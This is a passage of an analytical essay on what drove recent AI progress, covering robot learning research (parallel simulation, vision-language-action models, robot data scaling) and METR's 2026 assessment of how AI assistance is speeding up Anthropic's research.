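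OpenAI had to choose between the two kinds of research. Its robotics team had used PPO and simulation to teach a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. In July 2021, Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who had led the team, revealed that the company had disbanded it. He said that AI made enormous progress wherever data were plentiful and that a lack of data had been holding robotics back. OpenAI said it had decided to disband the team in October 2020, a few months after releasing GPT-3.

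OpenAI's decision to stop its robotics work was one company's judgement about where its effort would produce results soonest, and it began rebuilding a robotics team in 2024. But OpenAI wanted to build general AI, had strong robotics researchers and was free to continue, and it still decided that robots were the slower route.

### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton give a more recent version of the robotics explanation in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), arguing that AI is running out of human text and will have to learn from its own actions. They want AI agents to learn over months or years from the results of what they do, with rewards based on measurable outcomes, such as a person's heart rate or exam scores, instead of a human judge's opinion of an answer. Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind. It started with about 100,000 proofs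 written by people, then generated 100 million more by trying to prove statements and having a program check the results.

AlphaProof has no body, and neither do most of the agents that Silver and Sutton describe. Their argument supports learning by trial and error, which robots need but software can provide more cheaply. This fits Etzioni's view better than Brooks's. Trial and error also made R1 better at mathematics.

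LeCun is closer to Brooks. He wants AI to learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next and how an action would change it. In 2024, he estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have sent about 10¹⁵ bytes to the brain, based on about 16,000 waking hours at roughly 20 million bytes a second. That is about 50 times as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which came to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes.

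The comparison is weak because most of what the eyes send repeats what they sent a moment earlier, so the child receives far less than 50 times as much useful information as the model. Visual data also doesn't have to come from robots. In 2025, LeCun's colleagues at Meta trained a world model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of internet video and then added only about 62 hours of robot recordings.

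### Methods, data and the date of the speed-up

Robotics supplied some methods, including TRPO and PPO, which came out of work on simulated robots and games. Their influence on the training of language models is well documented. The real robots in the field trials contributed much less. Their developers mostly borrowed learning methods or did without them, and nobody has traced a technique from the desert races to a frontier language model.

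The case that robotics sped up AI by supplying data is weaker. The 2024 acceleration is clearest on tests of mathematics and programming, and recordings of driving or dishwashing are unlikely to help a model with either. Robot data could matter more for a future model that has to predict physical events, as LeCun expects.

Robotics almost certainly didn't determine when AI progress sped up. PPO was seven years old in 2024, and OpenAI had been using it on language models since 2019. OpenAI accounts for almost all of the 2024 speed-up in nostalgebraist's breakdown of the ECI, and by then it had been without a robotics team for more than three years. Members of the old team had moved to other projects and taken their knowledge of RL with them, so robotics may have helped OpenAI build reasoning models. But the company had held that knowledge since 2017, so something else must explain the timing.

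## Robot experiments: parallel simulation and large robot models

A robot that learns by trial and error needs millions of attempts, but a real robot can make only one at a time, and it can break. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* that extensive trial and error can damage a legged robot, which may make it too expensive even to find good training settings. Simulation removes both problems, and by 2021 a single GPU could simulate thousands of robots at once, so better hardware helps explain progress in robotics.

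### Thousands of robots on one chip

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, taught the four-legged robot ANYmal to walk over stairs, slopes and rubble. They used PPO, a method used on simulated robots and games that OpenAI later applied to language models. PPO alternates between collecting experience and updating the network. GPUs already handled the updates, but common simulators ran on CPUs and could simulate only a limited number of robots. The data then had to be moved to the GPU, which can take up to 50 times as long as the GPU's own processing. Rudin and colleagues ran everything on the GPU, including the physics simulation.

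The network runs 50 times per simulated second. It receives a robot's speed, joint positions and 108 measurements of the ground around it, and sets a target position for each joint. The nine-part reward is mainly for moving at the commanded speed, and it includes penalties for collisions and jerky movements. All the robots share one network. A robot that crosses its eight-metre square of ground starts next on a harder one, and a robot that covers less than half the required distance goes back a level. On the stairs, the step height increases from 5 to 20 centimetres as the levels get harder.

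With 4,096 robots, training took under 20 minutes for rough ground and under four for flat ground. Earlier projects took 12 to 120 hours to train robots to walk on difficult terrain, although the slowest produced a more robust robot.

Training was fast because it ran 4,096 simulated robots in parallel. Each robot took 24 steps in each of 1,500 updates, which is 12 minutes of simulated time, so each moved at roughly the speed of a real robot. Together, they collected 34 days of experience.

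Adding more robots stops helping once each one has too little time to learn from. The table shows how much simulated time each robot gets per update if the total stays at 98,304 steps.

| Robots | Steps per robot | Simulated time per robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 768 | 15 seconds |
| 1,024 | 96 | 1.9 seconds |
| 4,096 | 24 | 0.5 seconds |
| 16,384 | 6 | 0.1 seconds |

Training worked poorly when each robot's recording was shorter than about 25 consecutive steps, because a robot can't learn that a move was bad if the resulting fall happens after the recording ends. Using very few robots also made the result slightly worse, since successive moments in one robot's walk are nearly identical. Training time fell almost in proportion to the number of robots up to about 4,000 and more slowly after that. The best walking came from 20,000 robots taking 50 steps each, but training took much longer.

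The parallel method clearly succeeded, and it needed only one workstation card, an Nvidia RTX A6000, which can do roughly 39 trillion operations a second. Twenty minutes at that speed is less than 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, under a ten-millionth of the higher estimate of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1's RL. Earlier researchers had lacked mainly software, specifically a physics simulator that ran on the GPU. The result also came three years before the 2024 acceleration.

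### From simulation to a real robot

A network trained in simulation can learn to depend on details that the simulator gets wrong. If every simulated floor has the same grip, the robot may learn a gait that slips on other floors. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which means varying the simulated conditions so widely that the real world looks like one more variation.

Rudin and colleagues gave each simulated robot a different friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25 and added errors to its sensor readings, based on measurements from the real robot. They also pushed each robot every ten seconds, changing its speed by up to a metre per second. ANYmal's motors contain springs that are hard to describe in equations, so a separate neural network predicted the motors' forces.

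The trained network then ran on the real robot with no further learning, and the robot climbed up and down stairs. But it was less robust than in simulation. The real robot builds its map of the ground from laser scans, and the map was often wrong, especially at high speed, so the team had to limit the robot to 0.6 metres a second. Randomisation prepares the network only for the differences that programmers include in the simulation. They had included random errors of up to 10 centimetres in each height measurement, but a faulty map is probably wrong over a whole area at once, and separate random errors don't reproduce that.

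Walking also suits simulation unusually well. The simulator only has to track a stiff body that touches the ground at a few points, and the team saved time by ignoring collisions with most parts of the robot. A shirt is harder to simulate because it can crumple in countless ways and each fold affects the next. For household work, developers have therefore relied mainly on recordings of real robots.

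### How a vision-language-action model works

Most large robot models begin by copying people. A person steers the robot's arms by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the movements. A vision-language-action model then learns to reproduce those movements, usually starting from a network already trained on images and text from the web.

Google DeepMind's RT-2 shows the idea in its simplest form. As Brohan, Brown and colleagues explain in *RT-2* (2023), the model treats movements as if they were words:

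1. The model receives a camera picture and an instruction, such as to pick up a can.
2. It predicts eight tokens. One marks whether the task is finished, three set the change in the hand's position, three set its rotation, and one sets how far the gripper opens.
3. A program converts the tokens into a movement. Each of the last seven has 256 possible values, so if the hand could move up to 10 centimetres either way, the values would be about 0.8 millimetres apart.
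4. The arm moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats.

In training, the model predicts the tokens of the recorded movement, as a language model predicts the next word. The largest version had 55 billion parameters and was too big to run on the robot, so it ran on remote computers and completed the cycle only one to three times a second.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster design from the company Physical Intelligence. A network of about 4 billion parameters, which began as Google's Gemma 3, interprets the pictures and the instruction. A smaller network then produces the next 50 movements together, starting with random numbers and refining them in five passes. Fifty movements last about a second on most of the company's robots, and the robot carries out the first 15 or 25 before the model plans again. RT-2's method would need 400 tokens, generated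 one after another, for the same 50 movements, so this is another case of a parallel method replacing a sequential one.

Two more networks can help. One breaks a chore into short instructions, such as opening the fridge door. The other generates images of what the cameras should see a few seconds later. These images can show how to grip a handle better than words can.

The training data include clumsy and failed attempts. A model that copied them all would learn both good and bad technique, so people rated the recordings from 1 to 5 and marked the mistakes. The model sees these labels during training, and when it is used, the engineers ask it for quality 5 and no mistakes. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that Physical Intelligence considers this training recipe more important than the network's design.

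### Results in unfamiliar places

Google DeepMind tested RT-2 in about 6,000 trials. On familiar tasks it did no better than RT-1, a much smaller model without the same web training. On more than 280 tasks with new objects, backgrounds or rooms, it succeeded about twice as often. It could also follow instructions that the robot recordings didn't cover, such as moving a can to a picture of a heart. Web training had taught it what a heart looks like, but Brohan and colleagues found that it still moved its arm only in ways that people had demonstrated.

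Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data, using 14 sequences of three to six instructions, and reports that it followed most of them. It often succeeded more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, and 60–80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a robot that had never done them. This difference grows over a full day's work. At a 90% success rate, a robot would complete ten tasks in a row about one time in three, and at 70%, about one time in 35.

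In one test, the model folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all the laundry recordings it was trained on came from smaller robots. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten of the company's most experienced operators, who steered the same arms by remote control. The operators were also trying the task on those arms for the first time, and a person folding a shirt by hand would hardly ever fail, so the result is stronger evidence that skills can transfer between robots than that the model has human-level dexterity.

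The model also loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer. Its success rate rose from 5% to 95% when people guided it, according to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026), which adds that robotics has no widely accepted benchmarks for checking such claims. Ai and colleagues say that the robot recordings contained no examples of the task, but that similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in other groups' data. They admit that so much training data makes it hard to tell which tasks are really new. They later used the guidance to train the network that issues short instructions, and the robot could then do several such chores unaided about as well as with a human coach.

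Google built its successor to RT-2, Gemini Robotics, on its Gemini language model. When Google announced Gemini Robotics in March 2025, it reported that the model more than doubled the performance of other leading robot models on tests of generalisation. Google ran that comparison itself, as Physical Intelligence ran its own.

The best academic results are for much narrower systems. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024) trained a separate model for each of four tasks: pouring water, placing a computer mouse, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. In eight new places with new objects, the models' success rates ranged from 85% to 92.5%. With 40 trials per task, a measured rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate of about 77% to 96%. Still, four people collected all the recordings for the last two tasks in one afternoon, so getting a robot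 to do a single simple task reliably in a new room is no longer very hard.

Commercial use is a more demanding test, and the evidence there is less impressive. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence offered outside companies access to its latest models (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Customers train the model further on their own recordings, which suggests the general model often isn't good enough by itself. Later that month, the company had no revenue yet and was in talks with investors at a valuation of about $20 billion, and it acknowledged that real-world applications "are not easy" (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*).

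### What more robot data buys

Lin and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots to find out which data help. They trained models on recordings from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 places, each with a different object, and scored them in places they hadn't seen. Testers ran models trained on different amounts of data in random order, from identical starting positions, to reduce bias. The results roughly followed a power law:

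1 − score = β × *n*^(−α)

Here *n* is the number of places, a perfect score is 1, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. For the mouse task, the model scored 0.93 with 32 places, and the team predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191. Cutting the error from 0.07 to 0.01 would therefore take 37 times as many places, or nearly four times as many each time the error halves. The curve is fitted to only six points, and the team did not test the prediction.

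Repeating a task in the same place helped much less. The benefit levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per place, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 places. A warehouse robot that repeats one job all year would therefore produce many hours of data but little that helps a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Ai and colleagues found something similar in a much larger dataset. Removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on new tasks far more than removing a random fifth. They also trained eight models on laundry recordings, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of them, with or without quality labels. More data always helped the models trained with labels, even though the average quality fell, but adding the poorer recordings could make a model trained without labels worse. The training method therefore determines how much of the available data is useful, so the effects of data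 and algorithms are as hard to separate in robotics as in language models.

The company Generalist has the largest reported robot dataset. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports 270,000 hours of recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. As the dataset grew, the model's error in predicting the next movement fell along a smooth curve, and the company said that a lack of data no longer limits robotics.

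That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Generalist's curve measures prediction error, not whether the robot finishes the job, which is what customers care about. Lin and colleagues considered a similar measure and rejected it because it often failed to track performance on real robots. A small error in where the gripper closes can make the robot drop a cup, while a large error in its path through empty air may not matter.

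Five months later, Generalist released a successor trained on half a million hours. *GEN-1* describes the model as a step change in capability but says it "does not solve all tasks". The company told The Robot Report that for some tasks, robots need success rates above 99% to be useful. If errors fell as slowly as in the mouse experiment, raising the success rate from 90% to 99% would take roughly 80 times as many different places.

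### Whether web data help robots or robot data help AI

The evidence that web data help robots is strong. Brohan and colleagues trained a model with 5 billion parameters on robot data alone, and it did very badly. The same network did much better when it was first trained on web data, and better still when its robot training also included web data. Lin and colleagues compared two copies of a vision network on pouring water. The copy first trained on a large collection of images scored 0.90, and the copy trained from scratch scored 0.03. They had fewer than 2,000 demonstrations, too few to train a large vision network from scratch.

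*GroundingPI* (2026) reports that training a model to point at objects in pictures makes it better at learning robot movements. But Physical Intelligence's earlier household tests showed that knowledge from the web isn't enough.

Generalist may be an exception, since it says it trained GEN-1 from scratch on its own recordings. Web training may become less important for a company with enough robot data, but outside researchers haven't confirmed this with a comparison like Lin's.

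There is much less evidence that robot data improve AI in general. Brohan and colleagues kept web data in RT-2's training mix so that the model wouldn't forget what it had already learned, which suggests that robot data alone would have made it worse at other things. PaLM-E, a 2023 Google model and one of the two starting points for RT-2, was trained on text, images and robot data together. Its smallest version lost most of its ability to generate language, while the largest lost only about 4%. Robot data were a small part of that training and may not have caused the loss, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they improved the model's language.

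Robot data could still help with questions about physical events, such as whether a stack of plates will fall. A fair test would be to train two general models that differ only in whether their data include robot recordings, then compare them on tasks that don't involve robots. Until someone publishes such a test at large scale, the case for training frontier models on robot data remains speculative.

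### The 100,000-year data gap

The roboticist Ken Goldberg argued in 2025 that robots are about 100,000 years of data behind language models, because a person would need roughly that long to read the text used to train a language model. Generalist's dataset, the largest reported for robots, contains half a million hours, or about 57 years, so it is still more than 1,700 times smaller.

One reply is that robot datasets are growing quickly. Generalist's dataset nearly doubled in five months, and at that rate it would close the gap in about five years. But it would have to keep adding new places and tasks as well as hours. Goldberg himself proposes using conventional engineering to make robots useful now, so that they collect data while they work. For example, 100,000 robots working 16 hours a day would record 880 million hours in a year and a half.

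Another reply is that reading time is a poor unit for comparing text with robot data. An hour of reading covers about 15,000 words, while an hour of robot video contains far more data, most of it repetitive. Robots that start from a model trained on web data also don't have to learn everything from their own recordings. The gap is therefore better as evidence that robot data are scarce than as an estimate of when robots will catch up.

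Robot models also use little compute. π0.7 is built on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which Google trained on about 4 trillion tokens. That takes about 10²³ FLOP, or a thousandth of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2024. Even if π0.7's robot training used ten times as much compute as Gemma 3's training, the total would be about a hundredth of those runs. Robot developers can't simply build much bigger models, because a robot has to react several times a second and RT-2 was already too slow.

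### Whether robots can learn dexterity from video

Video of people could supply far more training data than remote-controlled robots, and several makers of humanoid robots are relying on it. Brooks argued in 2025 that today's humanoids won't learn dexterity this way, because human hands depend on thousands of touch sensors and video doesn't record touch. Someone tightening a jar lid, for instance, judges by touch when to stop. Speech and image recognition succeeded partly because engineers already had good ways to record sound and pictures, but they have nothing comparable for touch.

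The π0.7 experiments are partial counterevidence, because they suggest that dexterous work requires less touch than one might expect. The model receives only camera images and joint positions, yet it can fold laundry, peel vegetables and make espresso with simple two-fingered grippers. Its training included video of people, and Physical Intelligence has reported that robot models become able to learn from such video as they grow.

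But π0.7 also learned from many robot recordings, so it doesn't show that video would be enough. The robot can also see what it is doing in these tasks. Finding a key in a pocket or fastening a small button would test Brooks's claim better, because the fingers hide the object or can't be seen at all.

### Progress in robotics and in software

If the physical world had driven the acceleration, robots should have improved at least as fast as software. METR's 2025 comparison of time horizons included one physical task, driving with Tesla's driver-assistance software. The horizon for driving, based on drivers' reports of how long the car went before they had to take over, doubled about every 20 months, or grew about 1.5-fold a year. Horizons in science, mathematics and programming doubled every two to six months, or grew at least fourfold a year.

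One car company's software doesn't represent all of robotics well. The model has to fit on the computer already in the car, and volunteers supply the reports. Robot arms may have improved faster since 2024, but robotics has no long-running index like the ECI to measure this.

However, the slower pace has a plausible explanation. Reasoning training relies on long written answers that a program can mark at almost no cost. A robot holding a full glass can't stop to think for a minute, and often a person has to judge whether it succeeded, mop up any spilled water and refill the glass before the next attempt. In simulated walking, where no person has to judge or reset each attempt, training time fell from days to minutes.

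## Evidence from inside laboratories: AI speeding up AI research

Most AI research happens entirely on computers, unlike robotics, where somebody has to reset a real robot after a failed attempt. AI systems can write the code for an experiment, run it and read the results, so better AI could speed up the work on its successor. If this is already happening, the best evidence should be inside AI companies, which know how fast their unreleased models are improving and how their staff work. METR got an unusually close look at Anthropic and published its assessment on 5 November 2026.

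### What METR saw

METR's staff did the work between 12 August and 29 October. They describe the access as unprecedented in their summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* carries in German. According to Zvi, Anthropic gave them:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- past data on the efficiency of pretraining and RL, and on how well the company used its chips
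- figures for training compute in each area of work
- staff numbers, and records of who was behind which advances
- internal surveys, counts of code and spending on AI agents
- documents about research that AI had done by itself
- about 15 interviews with key staff.

Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive. Two of its researchers also spent a lot of time collecting data and doing analysis for METR, so the assessment wasn't wholly independent of the company's work.

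Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's roughly 100 pages before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on the removed material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports his reply that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

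The redactions weaken the findings about causes more than the finding about speed, because outsiders can see the benchmark graph but very little of the evidence on why the line got steeper. For that evidence they have to trust METR, which admits that this is far from ideal. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It also published its conclusion that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, which was awkward for Anthropic, its host.

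Even with full access, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together.

### Two years of progress in one

METR's main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which covers the company's unreleased models as well as its public ones. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. Progress that used to take a year now takes a little over six months (four to eight months across the confidence interval). Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that the past year brought as much benchmark progress as the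 previous two.

Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7x in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document that accompanied the model. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express lists three recent ones, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training finished between July and October 2026.

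METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with different benchmarks and with some models left out. Rodriguez, who hosted an 80,000 Hours podcast episode on the assessment, says almost every version gave a figure near two. The result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of the method, but every version relies on one company's models.

METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3x or 3x wouldn't be surprising. METR says this estimate could be too high, because the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and the index has at times understated the effect of new models in the real world. Rodriguez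 gives the example of mathematics, where AI's test scores haven't been rising much faster even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

METR had not expected this finding. It thought a marked acceleration would need some other input to grow remarkably fast, because each further improvement in AI tends to be harder to find and progress depends heavily on compute. Most of the team now accept a figure of about 2x, although some disagreement remains. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, and has since said he was seriously wrong. When people with access to hidden evidence change their minds and accept a conclusion they had not expected, outsiders have some reason to think the evidence is strong, though seeing it would be much better.

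### How METR assigned the causes

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It drew this conclusion from the company's own compute figures, which are more reliable than the outside estimates available for other companies.

METR's best guess is that about 80% of the present acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. If this means 80% of the extra speed, progress would be running at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, and AI raises that to 2 times. Most of the reasoning behind the estimate is redacted, but Rodriguez describes the parts that Anthropic allowed METR to publish. The timing fits, because the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Several researchers also said that AI had sped up their area a great deal, and there are early signs of Claude doing research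 by itself in several parts of the training process. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but according to Rodriguez they can't explain why it has lasted.

For now, AI mostly works as an assistant. One researcher credited it with some very promising directions, because people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked. This could plausibly speed up research if the company has enough compute to test the extra ideas. METR found no sign that a shortage of data, better algorithms, or compute for experiments or training would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

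METR thinks that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role in the late-2025 acceleration. But if those causes alone had doubled the pace, the addition of AI assistance should have pushed it well above 2x by now. Either the early causes have faded or the acceleration started below 2x and grew. dprkay favours the second possibility and guesses that the speed-up was about 1.5x for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently. A single straight line drawn through all the scores since October 2025 can't show whether that is right.

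Outsiders don't know what the other causes were. One Anthropic researcher told METR which explanation they favoured, but the published version gives it only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". Two of the 11 researchers whom METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. Hiring is a reasonable candidate, but steady growth in research staff would help explain only steady progress. To explain the acceleration, either hiring must have sped up or the new hires must have been unusually good.

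### Staff estimates and counts of code

Anthropic's staff report much larger effects than METR does. According to The Indian Express, people who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little thought. Making employees faster also doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. If it did, the AECI would be rising by about 180 points a year instead of 29.

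People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In a 2025 trial by METR, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had saved them 20% of their time. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than those Anthropic's researchers use now, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between the programmers' estimate and the measured result is still a good reason to distrust polls.

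METR had raised the same problem with Anthropic before. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and criticised its staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. It concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its case and had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially well before it could do all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that this case, too, relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see.

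Code output can be measured without relying on anyone's impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's engineers were producing, on average, eight times as much code each as in 2021–2025. According to Mint's summary of the company's share prospectus, *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the average engineer was contributing 45 times as much code per day by the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote 90% of the contributions in September. The two multiples have different baselines, so they don't show how much output grew between the two dates.

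Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research, and concluded that AI agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. Others at METR disagree with him. His conclusion assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. That is hard to defend, because an agent can write long programs that people wouldn't have bothered to write before, or use 200 lines where a person would have used 50. Whatever the right conversion from code to research output, code has increased 45-fold while benchmark progress has roughly doubled. Most of the extra code either doesn't advance the models or speeds up a part of the work that wasn't holding them back.

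### Whether reasoning training arrived late

nostalgebraist, who separated the ECI scores by company and found that OpenAI accounted for almost all of the 2024 speed-up, has a rival explanation for Anthropic's. OpenAI's models sped up once, in 2024, by a factor of about two. Anthropic's sped up once, in late 2025, also by about two. In 2024 the best models had time horizons of less than an hour, so AI assistance can't have done much for OpenAI's research. Reasoning training is the leading explanation for OpenAI's change, and Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit a year later. If so, its steeper line is the second appearance of an old cause, and it doesn't show that AI has begun to improve itself.

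Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a faster trend as well as a jump, and that trend has now continued for two years. One change in method can therefore raise the rate of progress for a long time, contrary to the argument that a one-off cause can't explain a lasting acceleration.

METR's finding about compute, as worded, doesn't rule the idea out. A company can get much better models by moving compute from pretraining to RL, as OpenAI seems to have done, without its total compute growing any faster. METR saw Anthropic's compute figures for each area of training, so it could have checked whether RL took a sharply larger share in late 2025, but the public version doesn't include a result.

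The timing is a weak point in nostalgebraist's reading. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write out long reasoning, in February 2025, eight months before the bend. For the reading to hold, Anthropic must have started early but taken most of the year to scale the method up or learn to do it well. That is possible, since OpenAI's gains also grew as it put more compute into RL, but nobody has documented such a delay at Anthropic.

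Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR says this could mean that Anthropic was catching up, or that it had tuned its models less to the tests than its rivals had. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but Rodriguez reports that he came away convinced. His check supports the claim that Anthropic sped up, which nostalgebraist accepts while disagreeing about the cause.

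### The jump from a larger model

Another objection, from the philosopher Toby Ord, is that Mythos, a family of models larger than Anthropic's earlier Opus flagships, came from a much bigger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. A line fitted to scores from before and after the jump will be too steep. Allowing for the jump, Ord gets a speed-up of about 1.4x.

Anthropic drew a trend line through its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and the line rose by 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only 1.0 point above it, close enough to count as part of the old trend. Anthropic attributed the gains in Mythos Preview to human efforts but gave no details.

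A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. At 29 points a year, Anthropic gained about 29 points in the year after October 2025. If 5.8 of them were a one-off jump, 23.2 are left, which is about 1.5 times the old rate. dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and got similar results:

| Treatment of the AECI scores | Recent rate compared with the old one |
| --- | --- |
| METR: one steeper line from October 2025 | 1.9x |
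| dprkay: a jump at Mythos and a new slope | 1.63x |
| dprkay: a jump, with the new slope starting ten weeks later | 1.69x |
| Ord: a jump at Mythos and a new slope | about 1.4x |

The third row allows for the time researchers need to get used to a better model and put it to work. dprkay also warns that the error bars are so large that the apparent change in slope could be noise.

The jump explanation may still be compatible with METR's finding that compute didn't accelerate, since Mythos Preview may have been on Anthropic's usual compute trend, with Opus 4.7 well below it. If better methods made Mythos Preview so good, Opus 4.7, a later model, should have benefited from them too, unless Anthropic trained it with unusually little compute. dprkay finds it hard to avoid concluding that size gave Mythos a large part of its lead.

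A jump can also raise the scores of later, smaller models, because Anthropic can train them on the outputs of Mythos. The best Opus models have recently gained about 35 points a year, faster than the Mythos line. At that rate they would soon overtake Mythos, so some of their speed is probably catch-up. But Claude Opus 5.5 and Model 3 have come close to the Mythos line, and dprkay thinks training on Mythos outputs can't fully explain that.

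Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, has replied to Ord that the test scores are only the part of the evidence that Anthropic didn't redact, and aren't the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the 2x figure more seriously. This is a fair defence of METR, but accepting it means giving more weight to evidence that outsiders can't examine. On the public scores alone, a jump followed by a speed-up of around 1.5x is at least as plausible as a doubling.

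### What Anthropic has said about itself

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, calls for stronger precautions once AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In the August risk report, Anthropic said that it didn't believe it had reached this point and that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, so the public statement was true, but readers would probably not have guessed how close the figure was to 2.

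In September, Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling. According to Zvi, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 puts the estimate at 1.5x or more. That month it also published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" from start to finish under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so they need an outside check. The index also doesn't show whether Claude leads the work that matters most.

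The index also fits poorly with the date of the acceleration. Anthropic's progress sped up in October 2025, when Claude led almost none of its research. AI-led research can't have mattered then, though Claude's help with projects led by people may have. If AI-led research had since become a powerful cause, the pace should have risen noticeably between February and August. The only public hint of such a rise is METR's remark that some growth rates have recently increased. Benjamin Todd extrapolates the index to Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, but a few months of data are weak evidence for that forecast.

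In a share-listing document filed on 2 November, Anthropic warned that it might be approaching the threshold. In an updated version on 10 November, five days after METR's report, it said the threshold should be treated as reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. This is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because the policy also counts a doubling that the company expects, and Rodriguez says the decision rested partly on what Anthropic expects from its next models.

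Anthropic has reasons to report either a high or a low figure for how much AI speeds up its research. As a company about to sell shares, it gains from the impression that the speedup is large. But crossing the threshold commits it to expensive security and makes regulation more likely. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. In his full statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that the company would publish its own analysis.

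### OpenAI and the limits of a single case

If AI assistance doubled Anthropic's pace, other companies that rely on it heavily should speed up too. OpenAI's researchers certainly use it a lot. By dprkay's reading of a graph that OpenAI published, its heavier users, at the 90th percentile, were each spending $7,500 a day on AI by 15 August 2026, twice as much as on 10 July. Doubling every five weeks would multiply that spending roughly a thousandfold in a year. Even if the real cost to OpenAI is a tenth of the listed price, dprkay expects only a few more doublings before the spending becomes unaffordable.

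Spending measures how much AI the researchers use, not how much faster they make discoveries. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since February 2026, though the company credits long-term investment more than automation. But Naam found slow progress on real tasks inside OpenAI, and the top ECI score among all companies' public models showed no new speed-up in the first half of 2026. This public evidence doesn't show a doubling like Anthropic's, but it doesn't rule one out, because the index leaves out unreleased models, and including such models raised the estimate for Anthropic.

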